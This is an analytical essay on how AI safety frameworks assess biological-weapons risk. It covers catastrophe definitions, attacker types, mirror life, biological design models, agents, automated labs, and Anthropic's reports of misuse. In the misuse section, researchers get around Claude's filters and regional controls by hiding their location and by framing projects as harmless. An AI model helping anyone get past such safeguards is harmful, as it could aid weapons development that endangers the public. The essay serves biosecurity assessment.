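Biosecurity researchers had a term for the largest biological harms, global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR), well before the current AI frameworks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017) defines a GCBR as an event in which a biological agent could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together could not control. The agent may come from nature, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. If unchecked, the event would cause great suffering and loss of life, and lasting damage to governments, economies, international relations or global security.

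The definition doesn't specify a death toll or require the agent to spread from person to person. The Center's examples include pandemics, artificial organisms and threats to food supplies. Contagion is the most obvious way for a biological event to get beyond anyone's control, but a crop disease that caused famine across several continents might meet the definition too.

Because the definition depends on society's ability to respond, the same pathogen could be a GCBR in one decade and a manageable outbreak in another. In a commentary accompanying the definition, Megan Palmer and three colleagues argued that fragile public health systems could turn an otherwise manageable risk into a global catastrophe. In another commentary, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch warned that even if a single biological event killed 100 million people, there was a good chance that nobody would recognise its scale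 at the start.

Later writers draw the boundary in different places. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, reserve the term for events that could severely damage human civilisation and might endanger its long-term survival. They call COVID-19 a "warning shot". *No Place to Hide?* ties the term to widespread infectious disease on a continental or global scale, and argues that the collapse of health care, supply chains and farming could kill many more people than the disease itself. Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely define a global catastrophe as 100 million deaths. Palmer, Tiu and colleagues, in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, observe that experts disagree even about past examples, with some considering epidemics the only global catastrophes in history and others saying they don't qualify.

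The threshold for CB-2 is therefore well below those in most of these definitions. An event on the scale of COVID-19 would meet Anthropic's criterion but cause far fewer than 100 million deaths, and Yassif and her colleagues would probably regard it as another warning. Even a correct argument that AI is unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in their sense may not show that the CB-2 risk is low.

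### Would an attacker want a weapon that spreads?

One objection to focusing on harm that spreads by itself is that hardly anyone would want to cause it. According to a competition paper published by NTI (2025), the main deterrent to using biological weapons for decades, apart from morality and treaties, has been that they can't be controlled, so a pathogen could harm whoever released it. A government that wants to win a war has little use for an epidemic that might kill its own soldiers and citizens.

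History gives this argument some support. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that in most years of the last century at least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme, but find only 18 cases of actual or possible use between 1915 and 2000. Uncontrollability can't be the whole explanation, because states also rarely used agents that don't spread, which are much easier to control.

The risk of uncontrolled spread deters only attackers who have something to protect and who understand the danger. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction, so uncontrolled spread would not have deterred it. Other attackers might wrongly believe that an outbreak would stay in one region. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest that even states could have reason to build such weapons as a deterrent if the political order became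 less stable, since a threat of mutual destruction doesn't depend on controlling the spread.

The NTI paper goes further, arguing that the old deterrent is weakening and connecting this to biological AI tools. For the tools to weaken it, they would have to make an agent's spread more controllable, or at least lead an attacker to believe they had. Either effect is much harder to establish than a tool's ability to help design a protein, so an assessor should want separate evidence for it.

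Most attackers would prefer a weapon they can control, which makes an attack that spreads by itself less likely. But if such an attack would kill 1,000,000 people and one that can't spread would kill 100, the spreading attack has to be 10,000 times less likely before the expected deaths are equal. It may be that unlikely, but the preference of most attackers isn't enough to show it.

### Can countermeasures put a ceiling on the harm?

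A second objection is that society would act to stop a disease from spreading. This objection has force because countermeasures can do more against a disease that spreads than against one that can't. A treatment that halves the fatality rate halves the deaths in either case. But if isolation, vaccines and caution reduce R, the average number of people each case infects, from 2 to 0.8, then each initial case leads to an average of only five cases, including itself, and an epidemic that would have reached 80% of the population dies out.

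How much countermeasures reduce the harm depends on how soon they take effect. If each case infects two others on average (R = 2), new cases double with every round of infection. A response that brings R down to 0.8 after five rounds results in a final total of about 190 cases for each original one. If it comes after ten rounds, the total is about 6,100. An assessor who relies on countermeasures therefore has to say how soon doctors would recognise the outbreak and how long the response would take, as well as whether a vaccine or treatment is possible in principle.

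During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists produced effective vaccines within about a year and governments imposed extraordinary restrictions, but there were still about 15 million excess deaths by the end of 2021. *For the Good of the Globe* attributes part of the pandemic's harm to poor international coordination of the response. Countermeasures surely saved a great many lives, but the harm still far exceeded the severity floors in the company frameworks.

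Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that the obstacles sceptics cite make human extinction from disease unlikely but do not rule it out. A disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and escape detection and treatment, and in nature a pathogen that becomes more deadly often becomes worse at spreading. But this trade-off comes from natural evolution, and biotechnology might allow someone to combine traits that evolution tends to keep apart. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also point to Native American peoples who lost more than 90% of their population after the arrival of European diseases, often several at once, to which they had no immunity.

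The sceptic's case is strong against the risk of extinction but much weaker against the harms that the company frameworks cover, because a disease can fail to reach remote islands and still kill a million people. The reply about biotechnology is also incomplete. Even if dangerous traits can be combined, it doesn't follow that anyone could do it reliably, and the agent would still have to perform outside the laboratory as its designer intended.

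### Mirror life

With mirror life, both the biological limits and the countermeasures might fail. Many biological molecules differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. Proteins in living things consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, while DNA is right-handed. A mirror organism would be made wholly of the reversed forms. None exists, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says the ability to create one is at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

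The distinction between bounded and self-propagating harm is also central to the debate about mirror life. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A molecule can't reproduce, so any harm would be limited to the people who received it. The Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), a note of a UK expert meeting, calls for research on these molecules to be clearly separated from research on anything that can replicate itself. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of the molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high.

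In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of almost 300 pages. They argued that immune systems and natural predators, which recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. The bacteria could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. WHO adds that most existing antibiotics would not work and that no vaccine would exist. Scientists could probably develop new treatments for people, but protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

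R, the usual measure of spread, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If mirror bacteria multiplied in soil or water and people caught them from there, the harm could keep growing even if R between people was below 1. An assessor who screened threats only by person-to-person transmission would then wrongly classify the harm from mirror bacteria as bounded.

Other scientists doubt that mirror bacteria would do well outside a laboratory. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". He compared the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that another scientist, Dr Perrin, objected to the lack of a deeper discussion of how the immune system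 could respond and of the many drugs that might help.

John Glass, one of the scientists who issued the warning, told Scientific American that many of them at first shared Ellington's belief, but their analysis convinced them that mirror bacteria could find enough nutrients. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* accepts that the organism would start at a metabolic disadvantage, but reports these scientists' view that a sufficiently robust one might thrive anyway. The two sides disagree mainly about whether freedom from predators and immune defences would outweigh a poorer diet. Nobody can test this directly without creating the organism, which these scientists oppose.

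A workshop in September 2025 discussed the disagreement but reached no consensus. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the discussions. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another said that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating organism. Participants also listed questions that researchers could study with mirror molecules alone, such as how quickly an immune system responds to them and what happens after repeated exposure.

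For an assessment of a current AI model, mirror life is at most a distant CB-2 scenario, and it makes sense to spend more effort on threats that someone could attempt sooner. If mirror life became more realistic, though, the usual method of estimating deaths from a release and a reproduction number would be of little use. An assessor would need to know whether the organism could survive in the environment, which experts dispute.

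## Which attackers do the assessments consider?

How much an AI system adds to the danger depends on who is using it. Assessors usually consider one or two types of attacker, on a scale from a single beginner to a government programme. The number of possible attackers varies with the weapon. Hardly anyone could attempt to create mirror life today, but many more people might try to obtain a weapon that already exists.

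| Attacker | What assessors usually assume | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | At most basic technical training, little money, no special access to laboratories | Explain, plan and troubleshoot, as a teacher would |
| Small group | Several people who divide the work, some money, perhaps one member with scientific training | Fill gaps in the group's skills, so that it needn't recruit outsiders who might report it |
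| Expert or insider | Years of practice; an insider also has legitimate access to a laboratory and its materials | Save time and help with problems outside the expert's specialty |
| Well-funded team | Millions of dollars and several trained scientists | Replace a rare specialist whom the team can't recruit |
| State programme | Permanent staff, secret facilities, no fear of the local police | Make research faster or cheaper, or supply expertise that a poorer state lacks |

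The scale combines skill, money and access to laboratories, but an attacker may have some of these without the others. A cult may have plenty of money but no competent biologist, and a laboratory worker may have the skill and access but almost no money. The scale leaves out intent because assessors assume that the attacker wants to cause harm.

### Choosing an attacker

Anthropic considers two levels of attacker, the novice in CB-1 and the well-resourced team in CB-2. Its example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international universities. Anthropic says it means a team that a real attacker could plausibly assemble. OpenAI divides human attackers by skill alone, with novices at its High level and experts at its Critical level, and does not mention budget.

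Read literally, none of the four thresholds covers a model that helps only experienced virologists who work alone and want to make a known weapon. Such a virologist has far more than the basic technical background in CB-1, lacks the team and money in CB-2, and isn't developing a novel threat, which OpenAI's Critical threshold requires of an expert. Microsoft's framework does cover such a model, because its Medium level includes some help to an expert with a known threat.

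The gap may rarely matter in practice, because a model that helps a virologist with a known weapon will probably help some novices too. Anthropic also widens the group once a model has crossed CB-1, recommending that the developer make a strong argument that individual users and fairly small teams, whatever their training, won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes the attacker in each threat scenario as a "threat source", along with the setting in which people use the model and the ability the model provides. The lab tested models on hazardous knowledge and on finding errors in laboratory protocols, and could not rule out that most of them had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risks. It said any further claim would require detailed threat modelling. This seems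 right, because a high score on a troubleshooting test doesn't show whether the person who benefits would be a beginner or a professional.

RAND (2026) uses attacker types to choose countermeasures. Its August 2026 report compares what different attackers can do at each stage from first idea to finished weapon, and where each of nine measures would slow them down. According to RAND's summary, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, controls on information and materials might stop individuals with few resources, but states and other well-resourced groups may get around them. Defenders therefore have to deter these groups by making an attack look costly and unlikely to achieve its aims. Evidence that a filter stops novices is thus of little use for judging the risk from a well-funded team.

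RAND considers only events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which also limits the attackers it considers. This threshold rules out a novice with a poison that can't spread, however likely the attack may be.

### What past attackers had

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the nerve gas attack in Tokyo, had far more resources than the novice in CB-1. It had money, premises, followers with scientific training and a clear intent to kill. The cult also sought biological weapons, but these are not known to have killed anyone.

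This failure is consistent with both sides of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Aum may have lacked practical skill, or it may have lacked only good advice at a few critical points. To tell which, an assessor would have to know why each attempt failed and whether better advice would have fixed the problem.

The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest a very different attacker. US investigators concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, but he died before a trial, so no court tested their case. If they were right, the attacker was an insider with expert skill and legitimate access who acted without an organisation, and he would have learned little from a chatbot. The five deaths are far below the severity floors in the company frameworks, but they don't show the most harm an expert acting alone could do, because the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people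 as possible.

Some attackers have more limited aims. In 1984 a cult in Oregon contaminated the salad bars of ten restaurants, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The cult wanted to incapacitate people, and nobody died. It managed to deploy a biological agent, while Aum never killed anyone with one, but the Oregon cult was attempting something much easier.

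None of these attackers was a lone novice. This could be because novices try and fail, or because they hardly ever try. A model that gives good advice could make a large difference if novices are trying and failing, but little difference if few try at all.

The record is also too small to estimate the frequency of deadly attacks precisely. Only one incident in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 43-year record of bioterrorism killed anybody. If deadly attacks happen independently and at a constant rate, the standard 95% confidence interval for a single event in 43 years runs from about one attack every 1,700 years to one every eight years. If AI multiplied the rate several times, it would take decades to detect the change from the record of attacks.

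Failed plots would provide more information, but most are unknown. According to a summary of a New York Times analysis by the Greek news site enikos.gr, Thomas Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities prevented, and how many the plotters abandoned because the work was too difficult. The abandoned plots are especially important because better technical help might have kept them going.

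### Do novices or experts matter more?

The main argument for concentrating on novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one adult in a million is willing to attempt mass murder with a disease. The US awards nearly 10,000 biology doctorates a year, or about 400,000 over forty years, so on average 0.4 of those graduates would be willing. If another 20 million people have some kind of science degree, 20 of them would be willing. An AI system that brought this larger group up to the level of trained biologists would increase the number of people with both the intent and the skill about fiftyfold, from 0.4 to 20.4.

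Several organisations expect a change in this direction, though not necessarily such a large one. RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, worries that more people will gain the expertise to create dangerous viruses. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk, because AI can help them search the literature, reason through protocols and solve problems. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds did significantly stronger work with AI.

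Counter-terrorism investigations in Britain now focus mainly on individuals and small groups, according to techUK's *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*, a summary of the domestic intelligence agency's threat update for 2025. Few of these people have shown any interest in biology, but there are many of them, which makes it harder to dismiss the lone attacker as purely theoretical.

Sceptics reply that few people have both the intent and the skill, and that an AI system can supply only the skill. The 20 people in the example would still have to choose disease over a gun or a vehicle, keep working through months of failure, and avoid attracting attention. Most would probably choose a simpler weapon or give up. The calculation also assumes that willingness is equally common in both groups, but people who train for years for a career in biology may be less inclined to mass murder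 than average. The trained group would then be less dangerous today than calculated, and the relative change would be larger if AI gave its skills to everyone else.

Intent may also depend partly on ability. RAND lists motivational barriers, along with technical and operational ones, among those that AI could lower. Somebody who once dismissed a biological attack as hopeless might reconsider if a chatbot made it seem feasible, even if the chatbot were wrong. This would lead to more attempts, though not necessarily more successes.

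A separate objection is that experts gain more in absolute terms. Suppose AI raises a willing novice's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a willing expert's from 10% to 20%. The expert gains 10 percentage points, while the novice gains only about 0.1, even though the novice's chance has increased a hundredfold. AI therefore adds as much risk through one willing expert as through about a hundred willing novices.

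If we multiply each group's added chance of success by its size, the 20 novices together add about 0.02 expected successful attacks and the 0.4 experts add 0.04, so the experts account for most of the increase. If AI instead raised a novice's chance to 1 in 100, the novices would add 0.2, five times as much as the experts. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how often a novice with AI would succeed. No test can measure a success rate of 1 in 1,000 for a complete attack.

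Evidence from other kinds of misuse is mixed on how much AI helps novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on how malicious users have tried to use Claude, found that individual hackers were running campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. People fear a similar change in biology. But in the report's cases of conventional weapons development, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. One group used Claude in place of software engineers to work on a guided rocket, and its test firing still appears to have failed. A biological attacker would also have to make something work in the physical world, so novices would probably gain less from AI in biology than the hacking cases suggest.

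The disagreement is also partly about timing. According to enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told The New York Times that chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that this could change as models built for biological research improve. The Belfer Center likewise ranks inexperienced users first in the near term and considers AI-assisted pathogen design the most consequential danger in the long term. If experts could use AI to create something much worse than any known weapon, counting successful attacks would understate how much experts matter. An assessment that tested only novices would miss this risk, which is a good reason for separate thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2.

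### Why states and insiders are mostly missing

Governments have run the largest biological weapons programmes in history, yet none of the main company thresholds mentions them. Google DeepMind's critical level refers to attackers with low to medium resources, which seems to exclude most states. There are reasonable grounds for this omission, since AI help with a known weapon would not be "net new" in OpenAI's sense for a state with an established programme. A developer can also do little to stop such a state, which could steal a model, train its own or use one that anyone can download.

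But states differ greatly. A state with money but few experienced biologists would closely resemble the well-funded team in CB-2, and an AI system might remove its main obstacle. A state could also pass a weapon to a group that acts on its behalf, or use a few of its own agents. According to the New York Times analysis, German agents secretly took bacteria to the United States and other countries during the First World War and killed thousands of horses and mules. It would be hard to classify those agents as either a small group or a state programme.

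AI might help even a state that already has experts to keep its weapons programme secret. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and its first deputy director defected to the United States in 1992. If AI allowed a few dozen people to do the same work, fewer people could reveal it. A threshold based only on whether a state can make a weapon would not account for this change.

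Anthropic's policy does include states in its threshold for automated research. The threshold applies to AI that could replace or dramatically accelerate large, top-tier research teams. For such AI, the company recommends a strong argument that no users, including those backed by top-tier states, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The threshold covers weapons development, among other fields. But for now Anthropic measures only the automation of AI research, which it considers easier to test and likely to come early. A model that greatly accelerated a state's weapons research without doing the same for AI research could therefore go unnoticed under this threshold.

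The same part of the policy covers insiders at AI companies, who may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product and might be able to modify a model. Anthropic recommends controls that would prevent even the most privileged staff, up to the chief executive, from gaining significant help towards causing a catastrophe. Its recommendations for CB-1 and CB-2 concentrate on people who use the product or steal the model, and don't discuss employees.

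Insiders at biological laboratories are likely to qualify for access to less restricted models. The Irish Times reports that Dario Amodei has suggested that programmes for vetted users could build on drug companies' existing protocols for dangerous materials. Such vetting would exclude most novices, but the man whom investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked with dangerous agents in his job and would probably have passed. An assessor who relies on vetting should therefore include a separate threat model for a malicious expert with full access, even if such people are very rare.

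### Reports of attempted misuse

Evidence about real users comes mainly from AI companies, which can monitor their own products. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases of possible biological misuse, chosen from activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All five involve working scientists, and in four the work had links to a state institution or programme. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, and says it does not claim the scientists intended harm.

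Press coverage made the cases sound more clear-cut. The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* best fits the opening case, in which Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military institute. Even in that case, Claude later helped edit papers from the same research. In another case, filters on the stronger models limited a researcher to weaker ones, which Anthropic estimated gave mostly clerical help over several weeks.

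The filters did little in the other three cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, and the filter allowed it because the project explicitly aimed to make a virus less harmful. Two researchers designed or redesigned toxins, largely without interference. Anthropic explains that it built the filter to stop novices from gaining access to known weapons with catastrophic potential, so the filter was not aimed at professionals working on new compounds.

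The cases are weak evidence of intent. Anthropic argues that skilled attackers hide their purpose behind research that could equally lead to a vaccine or a weapon. It cites Biopreparat, where most researchers believed their work was basic or defensive. The warning is fair, but it means that a user's innocent explanation can do little to reduce suspicion. Anthropic also points to users who concealed their identity or location. However, Claude was not available in the regions where many of these users worked, so even a scientist with harmless aims would have had to hide their location to use it. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its regional rules, so the bans are not evidence that the users intended to make weapons.

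Readers also cannot estimate how common such activity is from five selected cases. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. Because the search began with state institutions, it provides no evidence about novices. The company cannot see what people do with another developer's model or on their own computers, either.

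Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored activity. Anthropic concludes more narrowly that researchers whose work has both peaceful and harmful uses, and links to states that concern the company, routinely get around its access controls. It doesn't regard the cases as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat. The evidence supports Anthropic's narrower conclusion much better, although outsiders can't check the details.

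MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, has reported no biological case. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, said in a speech on 13 October 2026 that AI could "change the stakes" on existing or new bioweapons. In the fuller quotations in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he described this kind of misuse as "not yet realised" but gave it more weight than any other. Asked about it afterwards, he said that comparatively unsophisticated attackers might gain capability if AI guardrails failed. He also said that many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons over the past 25 years but had not found them easy to obtain.

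McCallum's account somewhat supports the view that a lack of ability, as well as of intent, has held attackers back. His judgement is worth taking seriously because he has access to secret intelligence, but he gave no numbers, named no plots and did not say how likely an attack was. "Not yet realised" could mean that nobody has tried, or that the authorities stopped people early.

Violent groups already use AI for other weapons. McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use it to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. The Irish Times reports University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, for tasks such as designing explosive devices. But Boko Haram used them for a kind of weapon it already knew well, and an assessor who treats such a group as a likely biological attacker has to explain why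 it would switch to a weapon that is harder to make and control.

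## Which AI systems do the assessments cover?

The companies' reports of attempted misuse concern their own chatbots. Biologists also use many AI systems that no chatbot company controls, so an assessment limited to chatbots may miss some systems an attacker could use. The table shows four types of system that matter in biology.

| Type of system | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | Explains, plans and writes code in response to ordinary language | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude |
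| Biological AI model | Predicts the properties of proteins or DNA, or proposes new sequences | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; Evo 2, which generates DNA sequences |
| Agent | Uses a language model to break a goal into steps, run other software and act on the results | CRISPR-GPT, which plans gene-editing experiments |
| Automated laboratory | Carries out physical experiments with robots | The equipment on which Coscientist, an agent built on GPT-4, ran chemical reactions |

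These systems can work together. For example, an agent might use a biological model to produce a design and then instruct an automated laboratory to build and test it.

### Wider access and higher severity

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) proposed what is now the usual distinction between the risks from language models and those from biological models. Language models mainly widen access by helping more people do what experts can already do, while biological models mainly raise the possible severity of harm, because they could help experts make an agent worse than any that exists.

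Unlike a search engine, a language model can combine many sources, adapt the answer to a beginner and mention a problem the user didn't know to ask about. Sandbrink also separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. The first is manual skill, such as pipetting, which a chatbot can do little to provide. The second consists of small adjustments that an expert could describe but nobody has written down. The third is knowledge spread across specialists in different fields. Sandbrink thinks a good AI assistant could supply much of the second and third kinds, which would make the barrier lower than sceptics suppose but wouldn't remove it.

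Sandbrink's argument about biological models relies on the possibility that a design tool could overcome the natural trade-off between how deadly a pathogen is and how easily it spreads. He considered terrorism with such a pathogen unlikely, because few people would want one and designing it would still take a lot of skill, time and money. He also called most of the risks he described speculative.

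The division resembles the one Anthropic and OpenAI make between known weapons (CB-1 and High) and mostly novel ones (CB-2 and Critical). But each company applies both of its thresholds to its general language models, so they evidently don't expect such models to affect only access.

Sandbrink didn't expect the division to last either. He suggested that language models trained further on biological data could become the most powerful design tools, and that people would use language models to operate the specialised ones. Biological models could also widen access if their designs worked without laboratory testing.

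### How agents weaken the division

Biological models are hard for beginners to use. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), users often have to choose a tool, prepare inputs, write scripts, interpret technical output and connect several tools. An AI agent could do much of this work, and the Forum cites tests in which agents already managed the early steps of choosing and running biological tools. Because the tools already exist, agents could widen access to them without any advance in biology.

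Coding agents have brought such help to ordinary researchers. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have made computational biology more accessible, because a researcher can describe the aim and leave the agent to write and correct the code. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that junior researchers used CRISPR-GPT to carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

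General models working as agents can now also take part in the kind of design that Sandbrink's division assigns to biological models. The same review reports that Claude designed new protein binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, and that laboratory experiments confirmed some of its work. Binders have many medical uses, and the result doesn't show that Claude could design anything dangerous.

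An invented example shows why this matters for an assessment. Suppose ten people can carry out an attack that kills 1,000. A language model raises the number of people to 100, and a biological model raises the deaths per attack to 10,000. The last column multiplies people by deaths per attack as a rough measure of potential harm.

| Systems available | Who can do what | Potential deaths |
|---|---|---|
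| Neither | 10 people, 1,000 deaths each | 10,000 |
| Language model only | 100 people, 1,000 deaths each | 100,000 |
| Biological model only | 10 people, 10,000 deaths each | 100,000 |
| Both, but only experts can run the biological model | 10 people with 10,000 deaths each, 90 with 1,000 | 190,000 |
| Both, and an agent runs the biological model for anyone | 100 people, 10,000 deaths each | 1,000,000 |

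If Sandbrink's division holds, adding up the separate risks gives about the right total. If an agent removes the need for expertise, the total is more than five times as large, even though neither model has improved. The last row likely overstates what attackers could do, because it assumes that the agent works equally well for everyone and that the newcomers can also build what the biological model designs.

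Some experts would rather keep the systems separate, and think the future lies in specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which don't plan and act on their own (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). Biologists may not accept being limited to specialised systems, because the convenience that would help a beginner with bad intentions also helps a doctor or a student.

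### What the frameworks leave out

AI developers write their safety frameworks mainly for their own general models. Tests of those models may include biological tools, but the frameworks don't require anything of the tools' developers. Most of those developers work at universities, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*. The largest training runs for biological AI models use about a hundredth of the computing power used to train the leading language models, so a law that identifies dangerous models by computing power would tend to miss them.

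Independent assessors also leave systems out, sometimes because they have no good way to test them. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab excluded autonomous biological research, the combination of language models with biological tools, and general biological models because no standard benchmarks existed, although it thought these systems could help attackers in qualitatively different ways. The lab also tested language models without outside software, even though four of the seven benchmarks in its laboratory troubleshooting experiment were designed for models that have it.

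The lab was open about the omission, and a poor test might have been worse than none. But its conclusion applies only to language models working alone. The difficulty of testing could also affect OpenAI's framework, which tracks a risk only if OpenAI can measure it. In both cases, a system can receive less scrutiny because it is new and hard to test, even if it is more dangerous than the systems that have benchmarks.

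Epoch AI's survey gives the best picture of how the makers of biological models assess and safeguard their own models. The researchers searched about 34,000 papers and built a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general language models. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard. The share was 95% among the leading language models and 1.4% (about 17 models) among the others. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 60% of those were leading language models.

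Many of the models counted in these percentages predict how a drug will bind to a protein or do something else with little potential for mass harm, so a missing safeguard is often unimportant. The survey may also have missed some safeguards. Epoch AI used language models to extract the data and checked by hand every entry that listed a safeguard, but it didn't check most of the entries that listed none. It also had little information about models that drug companies keep private.

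Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found a similar figure using an earlier database, with safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. This is probably the source of the widely quoted claim that 3% of 375 biological tools have safeguards. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post, repeats that claim from the International AI Safety Report.

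The share of dangerous tools that anyone can obtain would be the more useful number. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study that examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open source. The blog post says that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. If both percentages refer to the same 57 tools, about 13 were potentially dangerous, and eight of those were open source. Eight open tools could be a serious problem, but with a sample this small, reclassifying two of them would change the percentage a lot.

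### What biological models can design

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), by an expert committee of the US National Academies, assesses what biological models could contribute to three kinds of harm. The models could already design or redesign toxins, but the committee expected any resulting threat to be local. The models might also predict some features related to the severity of the disease a known pathogen causes, though poor data and the complexity of infection limited them. No available model could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset sufficient to train a model to do so.

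The committee therefore found that AI design tools had the clearest ability where harm is bounded and the weakest where it could spread by itself. It also stressed that a design must be physically made before it can harm anyone, and that the tools don't necessarily make that work easier.

In August 2026, a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford University published a result that complicates the committee's third judgement. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The team built 285 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). Some killed bacteria better than the natural virus used as the template.

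The viruses can't infect people. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who wasn't involved, told The New York Times (2026) that they weren't radically new and tended to be very similar to natural species. But King and colleagues found that one of them used a protein only distantly related to its counterpart in the template. The team left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show what a model trained on them could do.

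Whether the result contradicts the National Academies depends on what "from scratch" means. The team started from a well-studied virus and trained the model further on about 15,000 of its relatives, so the designs were variations on a known pattern. But the committee's statement was about viruses in general, and an AI model has now generated whole, working viral genomes. The statement needs a qualification, but the committee was mainly worried about viruses that could cause a human epidemic, and the experiment did not produce one.

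Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* likewise says that the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published a month after the study, found no published, experimentally confirmed case of AI designing a new human pathogen. The review treats each step from predicting a protein's shape to designing a dangerous organism as a separate achievement. A genome can be new and functional without being harmful, and to cause a pandemic, an agent would have to multiply in people, spread between them and make them ill.

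The National Academies had recommended an "if-then" approach, in which certain advances would prompt a new assessment. One trigger is a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. The phage models come close to meeting it, although a success rate of one in 18 may not count as predictable. An assessor who follows the committee's advice should at least revisit the 2025 judgement rather than cite it as current.

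Government rules don't fully cover this kind of work either. The US National Institutes of Health introduced a policy on high-risk research shortly before the study appeared. According to The New York Times, the policy bars experiments that would make biological agents more harmful, but doesn't prohibit designing viral DNA on a computer unless the work involves what the agency calls an "entity of concern". Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the newspaper that scientists have no agreed way to judge the danger of a virus that an AI model designs. For a natural virus, they can at least study past infections.

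### Automated laboratories and OpenAI's Critical level

Robots could weaken the barrier of hands-on skill, which Sandbrink thought chatbots would leave largely in place. Small demonstrations already exist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an AI system that planned and carried out routine cell culture with a two-armed robot, with results comparable to manual work.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger run in February 2026. GPT-5 proposed experiments, Ginkgo's automated laboratory carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The system lowered the cost of producing a protein by 40% over about 36,000 experiments. People still handled materials and improved the protocols.

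The run is good evidence that a general model can improve a physical process through repeated testing, but weak evidence about harm to people, because the work involved no pathogen and had a single, easily measured goal. The number of experiments can also mislead, because all 36,000 were variations on one task, whereas making a weapon would involve a series of different tasks that all have to succeed.

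OpenAI's Critical level partly covers such a series, because it includes a model that, when connected to equipment, could complete the whole cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The Ginkgo run was far from that level because people took part and the product was harmless.

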